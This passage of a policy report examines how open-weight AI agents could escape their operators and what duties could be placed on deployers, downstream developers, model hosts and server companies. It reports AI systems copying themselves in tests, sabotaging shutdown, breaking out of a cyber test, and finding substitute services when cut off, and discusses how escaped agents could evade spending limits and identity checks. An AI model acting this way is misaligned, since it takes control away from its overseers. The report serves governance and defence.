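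In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten is neutral about open-weight models and thinks the threat of an AI takeover from them is limited. He notes that nobody yet knows how to align AI, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals people intend. Because the big companies don't have AI under control, hobbyists can't ruin a situation that would otherwise be safe. If the companies later learn to align AI, their models will be about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones, and could warn people about the danger and help them prepare for it.

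*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that the greatest danger is AI systems improving their successors until nobody can contain them. Current open-weight models are not capable enough to do that and cannot work on a task for long enough, and small laboratories lack the computing power to use them for it. The frontier companies' internal models are far ahead, and the gap is probably widening. The author discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the argument can be judged without relying on the author's word.

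Both arguments are persuasive about the worst outcomes. A ten-person company's ordering agent is very unlikely to design a superintelligence. The arguments apply much less to bounded loss of control, in which an agent does great damage before people contain it.

Computing power limits small operators more immediately. According to 4o4 AI, the researcher Nathan Lambert argues that downloading a model's weights does not reproduce its real-world performance without the hardware and software to run it. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) puts Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models, at 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Air and colleagues put the rent of two such chips at $5 to $8 an hour, so 35 would cost about $63,000 to $101,000 a month. An escaped copy of K3 would need a similar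 set of machines, and somebody would probably notice if it took them.

This protection is weaker for smaller models. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in a third of the runs it didn't refuse, needs one older chip at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $720 to $1,440 a month. Small operators can also use a large model through a hosting company, but the company can monitor their requests and close the account. A fairly capable model that is small enough to run almost anywhere is the hardest to stop.

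#### Do defenders get better tools first?

Alexander's warning period helps only if defenders can use the stronger models. When Hugging Face's staff investigated the breach in July, the guardrails on closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable blocked their work because it resembled an attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The staff turned to open-weight models they could run themselves. The security firm Luta Security concludes that a lead in capability doesn't count if defenders can't use it when it matters.

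That problem looks fixable. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access. A ten-person company would find it harder to get such access during an emergency, and may not know the programme exists. The episode is also an argument for open-weight models, since the defenders relied on one.

### Why the gap may still matter

Developers can't recall released weights, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary*. If someone discovered a dangerous tendency in an open-weight model, every operator would have to learn about it and act separately.

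*Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) reports that Hugging Face holds two million open models, many of which run on a laptop, and that 79% of developers now build with open models. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer and a defender of openness, argues that a laboratory can cut off access only for its own customers, so there is no single kill switch. His argument weakens the case for relying on closed models, but it also means that nobody could switch off a widely copied agent.

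If 100,000 operators each ran an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of a serious escape each year, the chance of at least one escape would be about 10% a year. If the risk were one in 100,000 for each operator, the chance would be about 63%. Nobody knows the true risk per operator, but a risk that looks negligible to each one need not be negligible overall. Both estimates depend on failures being independent, whereas one flaw in a popular model or scaffold could affect thousands of agents on the same day.

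Alexander also favors waiting because he expects governments to do little before a disaster and a great deal after the first small one. He would save political effort for dangers that give no early warning. His argument for waiting is about criminals who use open-weight models to hack, and their victims usually complain. But an agent that quietly copied itself to a rented server might cause no visible harm for months. If its operator also said nothing, governments would have nothing to react to.

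### Dangers now and dangers later

The danger today comes mainly from the access operators give their agents. An agent with a payment account or control of a live database can do serious harm without copying itself or deceiving anyone. Most such accidents would be local, and the operator could usually end them by cancelling the agent's credentials. It would be more serious if someone deliberately released a self-copying agent. Air and colleagues think even people with few resources may soon be able to do this. The release would begin as misuse and become a loss of control once whoever released the agent could no longer stop the copies.

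Other dangers depend on better open-weight models. AISI put the leading ones four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, succeeded at copying in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse. If the same lag applied to copying, open-weight models would have matched it between June and September. The Palisade tests date from May, so they may understate what open-weight models can do. Counting the lag from July, open-weight models comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol would arrive between November 2026 and February 2027. This estimate is rough because the July breakout also involved a stronger, unreleased model, and because the best open-weight models may be too large for small operators to run.

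Cheaper hardware would matter as much as better models. As more businesses install GPUs, an escaped agent would have more machines to run on, and as capable models shrink, more of those machines would be powerful enough. Two results would be especially worrying. One is a test in which an open-weight model finds its own targets among normally defended machines and keeps its access for weeks. The other is a verified case in which an agent doing ordinary work, with no prompt designed to provoke it, copies itself to avoid a shutdown.

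## Duties on deployers and downstream developers

If the main danger today comes from the access that operators give their agents, operators are the obvious people to regulate. They decide which passwords and how much money an agent gets, and they are usually the first to know when it stops following instructions. EU law already sets out duties for some operators, and courts can make careless ones pay for damage. Researchers and legislators have proposed going further, but most of their proposals leave out small firms that run a single agent.

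### Deployers under the EU AI Act

Article 26 of the EU AI Act covers deployers of high-risk AI systems. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it;
- monitor the system, and if it may present a risk even when they follow the instructions, suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities;
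- report serious incidents immediately, to the provider first;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where they control them.

These duties would suit autonomous agents quite well. The duty to suspend is especially useful because it applies when there is a risk, while the duty to report a serious incident applies only after serious harm. But the risk must be to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, so a runaway ordering agent might not trigger the duty to suspend.

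The bigger limitation is that Article 26 applies only to high-risk systems, and the ordering agent isn't high-risk. It would become high-risk if it started sifting job applications, because employment is among the high-risk uses the National Law Review lists. Giving it a payment account and a command line makes an escape much easier but doesn't change its legal category.

A deployer can also become a provider, with heavier duties. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this happens when a company rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose a firm buys a general-purpose agent whose maker has ruled out its use in hiring, then uses it to choose between applicants. The firm becomes the provider and must ensure that a person can interrupt the system. If the maker had sold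 the agent for hiring, the firm would be only a deployer. A firm that builds its own hiring agent would normally be both provider and deployer.

None of this applies yet because the high-risk rules have been postponed. They start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and, according to the law firm CMS, on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study by the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that the AI Office was still drafting the related guidelines in June.

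Small firms will also have to prove that they comply. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisation chart is not evidence of oversight. A firm needs a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, a route for escalating problems and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Any firm that runs an agent unattended could use the same list.

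These rules do not cover hobbyists, because the Act's definition of a deployer, quoted in SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, excludes anyone who uses an AI system in a personal, non-professional activity.

### Liability after harm

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, applies much more widely. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes it as a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm people or property. It has no compute threshold, so it applies to a ten-person firm as well as a large laboratory. It can also cover dangers that legislators did not foresee, and firms that harm nobody pay no damages.

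A victim has to show that the operator was careless and that this caused the harm, which is difficult when the operator holds all the records. Williams and colleagues suggest that legislators could let courts presume the operator responsible in some cases. They also note that contracts can move the cost from one company to another, and that tort law changes slowly.

Liability has two more weaknesses in loss-of-control cases. Nobody can sue over an agent's escape that hasn't yet hurt anyone, although that is when it would be easiest to contain. A small firm also can't pay for a large accident. If a firm has $300,000 in assets and its agent causes $5 million in damage, the victims recover 6% at most, and the firm has little financial reason to guard against damage beyond what would bankrupt it. Compulsory insurance might help, because an insurer would want to know what the agent could access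 before agreeing to cover it.

### Regulating people who modify models

Williams and colleagues count scaffolding as well as fine-tuning as modifying a model, so their definition of a downstream developer covers the example company. It does not cover a firm that only installs a ready-made agent and gives it the firm's bank details.

Williams and colleagues have good reason to think modification matters. They cite a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, which examined techniques for improving a model after training. Most of these techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. But Williams and colleagues found few verified cases in which a modified model had caused concrete harm. Most of their examples concern misuse, such as fake pornographic images and advice on weapons, and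 so provide little evidence of how often a modified agent would escape.

#### Direct rules

A regulator could require downstream developers to register, document their changes, test the modified model, restore damaged safeguards or report incidents. It could then act against a dangerous modification without relying on the original developer. Through registration, the regulator would also learn how many downstream developers there are and what they do.

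The main reason for caution is the number and variety of downstream developers such rules would affect. One Microsoft service that lets customers modify OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. Downstream developers range from individuals to multinationals, so a single set of rules would fit few of them well. The cost of complying would be hardest on small firms. Some might leave the market, and others might ignore the rules because they couldn't afford to comply or didn't expect anyone to check.

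Quality could also suffer if thousands of firms had to write safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose), because there might be too few specialists to write them and too few officials to read them properly. Many downstream developers also know too little about the original model to identify the risks they have added. This problem is smaller with open-weight models, because a firm that holds the weights can run whatever tests it can afford. These objections apply strongly to burdensome duties such as writing safety cases, but much less to a duty to name a responsible person or report an escape.

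#### Rules passed down through the original developer

Regulators could instead make the original developer responsible for reducing the risks of modification. The developer might have to vet customers, watch for prohibited fine-tuning, limit how much customers can change the model, or leave a safety margin for changes it can't predict. Williams and colleagues compare this to the EU's rules on chemicals that can be used to make explosives, under which sellers must check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose.

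This works best for closed models, because an open-weight developer usually has no buyer to check. Williams and colleagues accept that many of these measures would be impractical for open models. They also warn that developers might respond by banning modifications altogether or storing customers' conversations for long periods as proof of monitoring. A company could also set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the rules prohibit the parent from doing.

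#### Voluntary guidance

Guidance could advise firms to modify only models whose developers supply documentation and accept incident reports, and to assess any change that might have increased the risk. Such guidance needs no new legislation, and a court could use it to decide what reasonable care means, but careless operators are unlikely to read it.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance and adding duties for original developers when governments regulate them. They would regulate downstream developers directly only if evidence showed that modified models were still causing enough harm to justify it. This order is sensible for harms with visible victims but works less well for loss of control. The operators who would have the evidence have no duty to report it, so a light reporting duty may have to come first.

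#### A narrow target group

If direct rules become necessary, Williams and colleagues would limit them to people who modify an already regulated model. A downstream developer would have duties only if it knowingly made significant changes to the model's safeguards or had other reason to believe that its changes created an unacceptable risk. Such reasons might include a warning from the original developer, a large increase in the model's ability in a dangerous field, or heavy use of compute, perhaps 10% of the threshold for original developers. A developer that met either condition would have to register, then show either that its changes were safe or that it had dealt with the risk, for example by confining the model to a restricted environment.

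The example company would fall outside this group. Ten per cent of the EU threshold is 10^24 FLOP, about 28,000 times what the company used to fine-tune its first model, and the company did not intend to change any safeguards. Its fine-tuning might still have weakened them by accident, since earlier experiments found that fine-tuning on ordinary data can do this. The proposed test would catch someone who deliberately removes a model's refusals, which is mostly a misuse problem, but would miss most accidental damage to safeguards.

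An appendix to the study lists other ways to choose who is covered. The table applies some of them to the example company.

| Possible criterion | Does it cover the example company? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue or number of employees | No | Poor guide to risk |
| Compute used for the modification | No | Misses cheap changes that remove safeguards |
| Marked gain in capability | Probably not | Someone has to test the modified model first |
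| Any fine-tuning | Yes | Ignores how much the model changed |
| Control of the model's weights | Yes | May unfairly penalise open models |
| Original developer has no way to monitor changes | Yes | May unfairly penalise open models |

Each criterion that covers the company would also cover almost everyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model. The only criterion on the full list that comes close to addressing what an agent can access is whether the developer releases the modified model for use in open-ended environments.

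### Ball's draft statute

The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft bill for Congress by the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025), has a simpler rule for who is responsible for a modified model. It treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the fine-tuned model. There is no one-third rule, so nobody has to work out how much compute the original developer used. The example company would become a developer as soon as it fine-tuned its model.

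That status would bring few duties. Only developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years would have to publish a safety framework. A language model developer would have to publish a document describing how its model should behave if the model is made for children, or if the developer has at least 25 million monthly users and minors might use its products. Ball leaves most other cases to the courts.

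Under the draft, courts would consider how the developer distributed the model and whether anyone had "material control", meaning both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct, manage or modify the system in the context that caused the harm. With an open-weight model, the operator would usually have this control. The draft creates no presumption either way, so a court could still find the original developer liable.

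The material control test is hard to apply to an escaped agent. If the agent copies itself to a server that the company doesn't know about, the company can no longer direct the copy and could argue that nobody had material control when the harm happened. A court would probably consider the earlier decision to give the agent a payment account, but the draft doesn't settle the point.

Calling the fine-tuner a developer also affects state law. For three years, states could not impose new duties on developers in certain areas, including disclosure of safety assessments, if those duties regulated how developers train, evaluate or release models. States could still regulate use and deployment, as they could under the FRONTIER bill. A state might therefore be able to make the example company report an agent that it couldn't stop, but not publish tests of its fine-tuned model.

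### Duties aimed at loss of control

Legislators could instead base duties on what an agent can do without approval, such as spending money, running code or opening accounts, regardless of who trained or modified the model. Enforcement would be the main difficulty. If there were 100,000 operators and a regulator inspected 100 of them a year, each would have a 0.1% chance of inspection, and a $10,000 fine would cost a non-compliant operator $10 a year on average. Duties will therefore work best when they protect the operator, or when a bank or supplier checks compliance in the normal course of business.

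#### A named person for each agent

Each agent could have a named person with the authority and passwords to stop it. The operator would also keep a short record of the agent's model, scaffold, machines and accounts. Williams and colleagues describe a precedent in European food law, which requires every food business to know who supplied a product and whom it supplied in turn, so that officials can trace contamination in both directions.

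Writing the record might take a small firm an hour per agent. A regulator would rarely see it, but a bank could ask for the person's name before opening an account for an agent, and computing providers could include it in their identity checks. The duty would mostly help people who find a stray agent on their network and need someone to call. It wouldn't stop someone determined to stay anonymous, who could give a false name or use services that don't ask.

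#### Logs

Storing logs is cheap. If an agent makes 1,000 model calls a day and each adds 10,000 tokens to the log, at about four bytes a token, it produces 40 megabytes a day, or about 7 gigabytes in six months. The main costs are keeping the logs somewhere the agent can't change them, protecting any personal data in them, and paying someone to read them.

An authority would normally ask for logs only after an accident. According to the IAPP article, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't show that the policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its records. Scaffold authors could help careless operators by making logging the default, but an anonymous operator could delete the records.

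#### Limits on credentials and spending

A spending limit is probably the most useful of these duties when the operator is careless, because the bank applies it to every payment. A chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so a $200 limit would cover four to eight days of running an escaped copy. A model as large as Kimi K3, which needs about 35 newer chips, would use up the $200 in roughly two hours.

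Passwords that expire after a day limit an escaped agent in a similar way, provided it can't use one to create another. A rule would therefore need to stop agents from opening accounts or issuing new credentials without a person's approval. Approvals take staff time. An employee who spent two minutes on each of 20 orders a day would spend nearly 170 hours on them over 250 working days. Requiring approval only for orders above a set amount would take far less time and might make the employee less likely to approve everything by habit.

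These limits do not stop an agent that, like those in the Palisade tests, breaks into someone else's machine instead of renting one. An anonymous operator could avoid the bank's limit by paying in cryptocurrency.

#### A tested means of shutdown

The closest thing to a shutdown duty in American legislation is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It was still a bill in mid-September (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026), and it faces the same January deadline as the FRONTIER Act.

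Companies covered by the proposed US AI Kill Switch Act would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off individual users and shut the whole system down. They would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. The Department of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, such as a partial restriction, and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an order. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order itself, and officials would have no direct access to its servers.

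A company is covered only if it meets all of these conditions:

- it operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at current cloud prices, or a system that incorporates one;
- it offers that technology to others through a hosted service or similar means;
- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year.

The compute condition depends on the price of chips. If a chip sustained 10^15 operations a second and rented for $3 an hour, $100 million would buy about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, slightly more than the state laws' threshold. At that price, the example company's first model would have cost $25 million to train and its larger model $250 million. The company would be exempt with either model because it does not offer the technology to anyone or earn anything from selling it. A developer that published a large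 model's weights and made little money from hosting it would also be exempt.

The department would have to revise its definitions within 90 days and every year after, taking into account the burden on small businesses and how developers make weights available. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, the definitions could move in either direction, widening or narrowing coverage. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would stay exempt.

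The bill would still affect some small operators indirectly. If a firm's agent ran on a covered company's servers and sabotaged an instruction to shut down, the covered company would have to report the incident once it knew, and it would already be able to suspend the firm's account. Neither measure would help if the firm were running a downloaded model on its own.

It is unclear whether the bill would have covered the July breakout that prompted it. Covered incidents exclude red-teaming "or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a cyber test. The bill says that red-teaming must happen in a controlled environment, so one could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out. The bill doesn't define "other structured testing".

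Critics doubt that the bill would work even for large companies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use the law quickly against an intrusion. He also expects companies to stop at the legal minimum, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". That worry is reasonable for laboratories that already compete on safety but less persuasive for small operators, many of whom may have no shutdown procedure. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the separate problem that models might copy themselves or disable the switch.

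A small operator would need a much simpler shutdown test than the bill describes. Every few months, someone could stop the agent from a separate machine, cancel its passwords, and check the next day that nothing had restarted and that no unfamiliar accounts or servers had appeared. This might take two or three hours. It would reveal a forgotten restart program or a password that nobody knew how to cancel, though it wouldn't show how the agent would behave if it had a strong reason to keep going. An insurer or a large customer could ask for the date of the last test, but nobody could check an operator with neither.

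#### Incident reports from operators

A duty on operators to report a loss of control would need a clear trigger. The Kill Switch Act's definition of loss of control includes any case, outside structured testing, in which a covered system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. If that definition applied to every small firm, it could include an agent that took a harmless shortcut. A narrower rule might require a report when an operator has tried for an hour to stop an agent and failed, or has found it running on a machine or account that nobody authorised. If 1% of 100,000 operators had such an event each year, the regulator would receive about 20 reports a week, which a small team could read.

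The reporting deadline also matters, because each replication in the Palisade tests took between 30 minutes and an hour. A report that arrives after 15 days would be too late to help anyone contain a spreading agent. A phone call within a day, followed by a short written account, would be more useful and would take a firm perhaps half a day of work.

Operators may stay silent because a report is evidence of their own carelessness. The Kill Switch Act eases this problem for the companies it covers. It exempts their reports from public-records requests, forgives minor violations that they correct within 30 days, and makes voluntary disclosure a factor in setting penalties. A law for small operators could copy all these provisions. Anonymous operators still wouldn't report, so the regulator would also need to accept reports from banks, hosts and the owners of machines that an agent had entered.

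### The example company under these duties

None of the existing or proposed laws in this section would require the example company to be able to stop its ordering agent. Article 26 won't cover the agent even after December 2027, unless the company starts using it for something like hiring. The company would receive guidance under Williams and colleagues' approach and count as a developer under Ball's draft, but it would have no legal duties under either. The Kill Switch Act doesn't apply to the company. If the agent injured someone or damaged their property, the company could be liable in tort.

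Under the operator duties, the bank would have refused the agent's attempt to rent a second server on the night of the shutdown, because the purchase needed approval. If the company had set only a $200 limit, the agent could have rented the server and copied itself there, but the money would have run out within days. When the named employee checked the accounts the next morning, she would have found in the logs which provider the agent had paid. She would then have cancelled the card and the email password, called the provider to have the server switched off, and reported the escape the same day.

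Setting this up might take two working days, and a two-hour monthly check would bring the first-year total to about 40 hours. That is a real burden for ten people, though far less than an annual audit. If the agent had broken into a stranger's machine instead of renting one, the spending limit would have been useless. The company could still have cancelled the passwords and, if its logs showed who owned the machine, sent them to the owner.

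## Duties on model hosts and computing providers

In the escape described above, an employee found the agent's second server and asked the company that owned it to switch it off. None of the frontier laws requires a server company to act on such a request, and an anonymous operator would not make one. Model hosts and computing providers serve both careful and careless operators, and a regulator could supervise them far more easily than 100,000 small firms. Their options for dealing with a loss of control depend on how much of it they can see.

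### What each company can see and switch off

Sites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and Alibaba's ModelScope host model files for others to download. They can delete a file or require people to apply for access, but they can't track copies people have already downloaded.

Inference companies run open-weight models for customers. They receive every request an agent sends to these models, and could refuse a request to find a way around a shutdown.

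Server companies rent out machines and let customers choose the software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists what these companies already record for billing and fraud detection, including chip type, hours used, power drawn and network traffic. These records don't show what a model wrote. But a server company can switch off a machine, which stops every program on it, including a copy of an agent that the agent's operator can't reach.

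Some companies do several of these jobs. Hugging Face stores model files and also lets visitors try some models on its own machines, so a law would have to attach duties to each activity.

### How storage sites moderate models

In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open model on more than 130 million posts from an extremist section of the forum 4chan. He uploaded the result to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan and used it to post more than 30,000 messages on the forum. Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case and had to improvise (Gorwa and Veale, 2023, *Moderating model marketplaces*). Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, first offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let visitors run it easily. Staff later blocked access completely.

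As of August 2023, Hugging Face prohibited a long list of content, including malware, code designed to break into computers, and anything that "harms others". The list did not mention models that evade their operators, though its broadest entries would have let the company remove them. The company may have changed the list since. Such terms allow a site to remove content but don't require it to.

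Gorwa and Veale write that a site can judge a model by what its developer intended, by misuse that has already happened, or by what people could do with it. Intent is the easiest to check, and it works for models advertised as having their refusals removed. It is almost useless for loss of control, because hardly anyone uploads a model intending it to escape from its users. If a site waits for misuse, other people will already have copies by the time it acts. The remaining option, judging what the model could do, takes the most work.

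Even models that should be easy cases for removal are common on Hugging Face. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models published there between January 2024 and March 2026 whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. This is evidence about misuse rather than loss of control, but it suggests that sites remove little when the law doesn't require removal.

### What the law requires of storage sites

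The EU's Digital Services Act governs online services that carry other people's material. Hosting services must enforce their own terms proportionately, give reasons when they remove content, and let people report illegal content. A host that learns of illegal content and fails to act quickly can become liable for it, but the Act doesn't require hosts to search for it.

These duties help only if the content is illegal, as some models may be. British law on indecent images of children, for example, covers data that someone could convert into such an image, and Gorwa and Veale think a generative model could meet that definition. None of the laws covered so far makes it illegal to share a model that might avoid a shutdown, so a complaint about such a model would not oblige a host to remove it.

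The Digital Services Act's heaviest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in August 2023, and Hugging Face published no figure. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had more than 18 million users worldwide in September 2026, so it is probably below the threshold, though the EU's count may also include visitors without accounts.

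The AI Act does not treat sites that host models as developers or deployers. Gorwa and Veale note that these sites might count as distributors, but that this would conflict with the rules protecting hosts from liability for users' uploads. National regulators can use general product-safety powers to order takedowns and demand cooperation.

None of the American frontier laws requires a storage site to remove a particular model. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders come closest. They might bind a site that hosts the developer's own page, but probably not one that hosts a copy uploaded by someone else.

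### What a host would have to detect

Sites can find known illegal images by comparing each upload with a list of digital fingerprints. The images themselves are illegal, so the software doesn't need to know what anyone will do with them. Whether a model file leads to a loss of control, however, depends partly on the scaffold and passwords that an operator adds later, so the same file could be harmless in one firm and dangerous in another.

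To judge a model, a host would have to run it as an agent and watch what it did. Fifty runs of 45 minutes, the middle of the range in the Palisade Research tests, would take 37.5 hours and cost about $38 to $75 on a chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Testing all 3 million models on Hugging Face this way would cost roughly $110 million to $225 million, even if each one fitted on a single chip.

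False alarms would be a bigger problem than cost. If 300 of the 3 million models were dangerous, and the test caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would flag 270 dangerous models and about 30,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged models would be dangerous.

A host also cannot easily recognise models derived from one it already knows to be dangerous. Compressing or fine-tuning a model changes its weights, so an exact fingerprint no longer matches. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that tracing ancestry across a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models. Existing methods also work poorly on merged or distilled models.

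A more modest duty could still help. A host could test its most downloaded models, perhaps with a government institute, and require uploaders to name the model they started from and say whether they removed safeguards. If somebody discovered a dangerous flaw in a model, the host could find the models declared as based on it and warn people who had downloaded them. A warning would be more useful than a deletion to operators who want to keep control, because deletion does not affect copies that are already running.

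#### Copies held elsewhere

10a Labs found that other users repackage each original uncensored model an average of 2.4 times, usually compressing it to run on ordinary computers. Users made about 1,800 repackaged versions of one uploader's 192 originals. Many copies are in other accounts or on Ollama, a separate registry and tool for running models locally, so deleting an original leaves most of the supply in place.

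However, three accounts produced 52% of the 8,164 compressed versions, so a host could check a few prolific accounts more closely instead of watching thousands of uploaders. But others could take over these accounts' work, much of which is automated. Making new uncensored originals has also become easier since the release of Heretic, a tool that strips a model's safeguards with one command. The number of new originals rose from about 89 per month before the release to about 338 per month afterwards.

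The speed of takedowns also matters. Casper and colleagues put downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month. At that rate, a takedown that took a week would allow perhaps 700,000 more downloads, though automated systems probably account for many of them.

#### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every developer's models and would not require Nvidia's chips. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) reported that he resigned in November. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

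Hugging Face would remain the host after its sale to Nvidia, so it would keep the same duties under the Digital Services Act. But the sale might change whether a law that exempted small companies applied to it. California's SB 53 and the AI Kill Switch Act both count the revenue of a company's affiliates. If a law for hosts did the same, with a threshold of $500 million, it would cover Hugging Face as part of Nvidia even if the site's own revenue were below the threshold.

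If Nvidia bought Hugging Face, it could pay for much more testing than Hugging Face can, but it would have a conflict of interest. Nvidia publishes its own open-weight models and sells chips to people who run everyone else's, so it would profit from wide distribution while deciding which of its rivals' models to remove. The Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

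### Companies that run open models

An inference company is in the best position to notice an agent getting out of control. It could scan the agent's tool requests for signs that the agent is trying to copy itself, open accounts or change its own permissions, and hold those requests until a person at the customer's firm approves them.

Some inference companies sell access to unrestricted models. Venice.ai commissioned a Mistral model with its refusals removed, and 10a Labs lists one of its uncensored models at $0.20 per million input tokens. At that price, an agent that read 10 million tokens a day could run for 100 days on $200, ignoring the charge for its output. The same $200 would rent a chip for four to eight days. A spending limit therefore restrains an agent much less on a hosted model than on a rented chip, so the host's own monitoring matters more.

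Closing the account might also just move the agent elsewhere. In the test that Wiblin describes, Claude Opus 4.6 found a free substitute online. Several companies may offer the same open-weight model, so they would have to warn each other about agents they had cut off.

### Identity checks by server companies

Banks must verify who their customers are, a practice called "know your customer". Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose the same for companies that rent out AI chips. The provider would track each customer's total computing use and, before it reached a set threshold, verify the company, its owners and its directors, and ask what the computing was for. It would also keep records, watch for changes in use and report high-risk customers to the government.

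Egan and Heim mention escaped agents in a footnote, where they say providers should verify that anyone renting computing power is a legitimate legal entity. Their scheme would rarely require this check, because it sets its threshold for total computing at the scale of frontier training and leaves out the computing used to run models. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, a copy of an agent running on one A100 chip would take about 1,000 years to reach it.

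The check could also fail at a much lower total. The example company's agent would rent the server in the name of the company, which is a legitimate legal entity. The agent might find the tax number, registered address and directors' names in the company's records. A useful check would have to confirm that a person had asked for the server, for example by calling a number from the public company register. Identity checks are more of an obstacle to an agent that has no real company to name.

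#### What became of the American rules

A 2021 executive order told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of American server companies, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI added to it. The department published its proposal in January 2024. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* explains that the government would have reviewed each provider's checks and could have barred service to some customers. President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order a year later. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which relies on a copy from March 2025, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

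A different rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre has such customers, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign.

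The rule is an export control that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) presents as a way to stop foreign companies getting around limits on chip shipments. It would do almost nothing about an escaped agent. A copy of Kimi K3 on 35 chips would use less than 5% of the threshold. The rule also depends on where a customer has its headquarters and does not require checking whether a person opened the account. It may still lead data centres to keep better records of their customers.

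Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had earlier advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have expanded its authority.

### Finding an abandoned agent

An agent that keeps running after its operator loses interest, or that pays its own bills, would look much like an ordinary customer to a computing provider. Ansari reports that software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, but an escaped agent would run a model without needing to train one. It would also use little power. Training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, while a 700-watt chip uses about 17.

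A better sign is whether a person still takes responsibility for the account. A server company could ask a named person each month to confirm that the machine should keep running, and suspend it if nobody did. The request should go to a phone or security key that the agent can't reach, because an agent with access to the customer's email could reply in that person's place. For agents that pay for their own servers, the company could require payment from a bank account in the name of a verified customer. That would make escape harder but not impossible, since models have passed simplified versions of financial identity checks in AISI's tests.

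Monthly confirmation would also suspend legitimate customers who forgot to respond. If a company had a million customers and 1% missed the deadline, it would suspend 10,000 legitimate accounts in a month. It could reduce the damage by sending several reminders and blocking outgoing connections before it stopped a customer's machine.

### Switching off the server

Server companies would need a procedure that works when the caller is frightened and the facts are unclear:

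1. Call the customer's registered contact back, so that a fraudster can't shut down a competitor.
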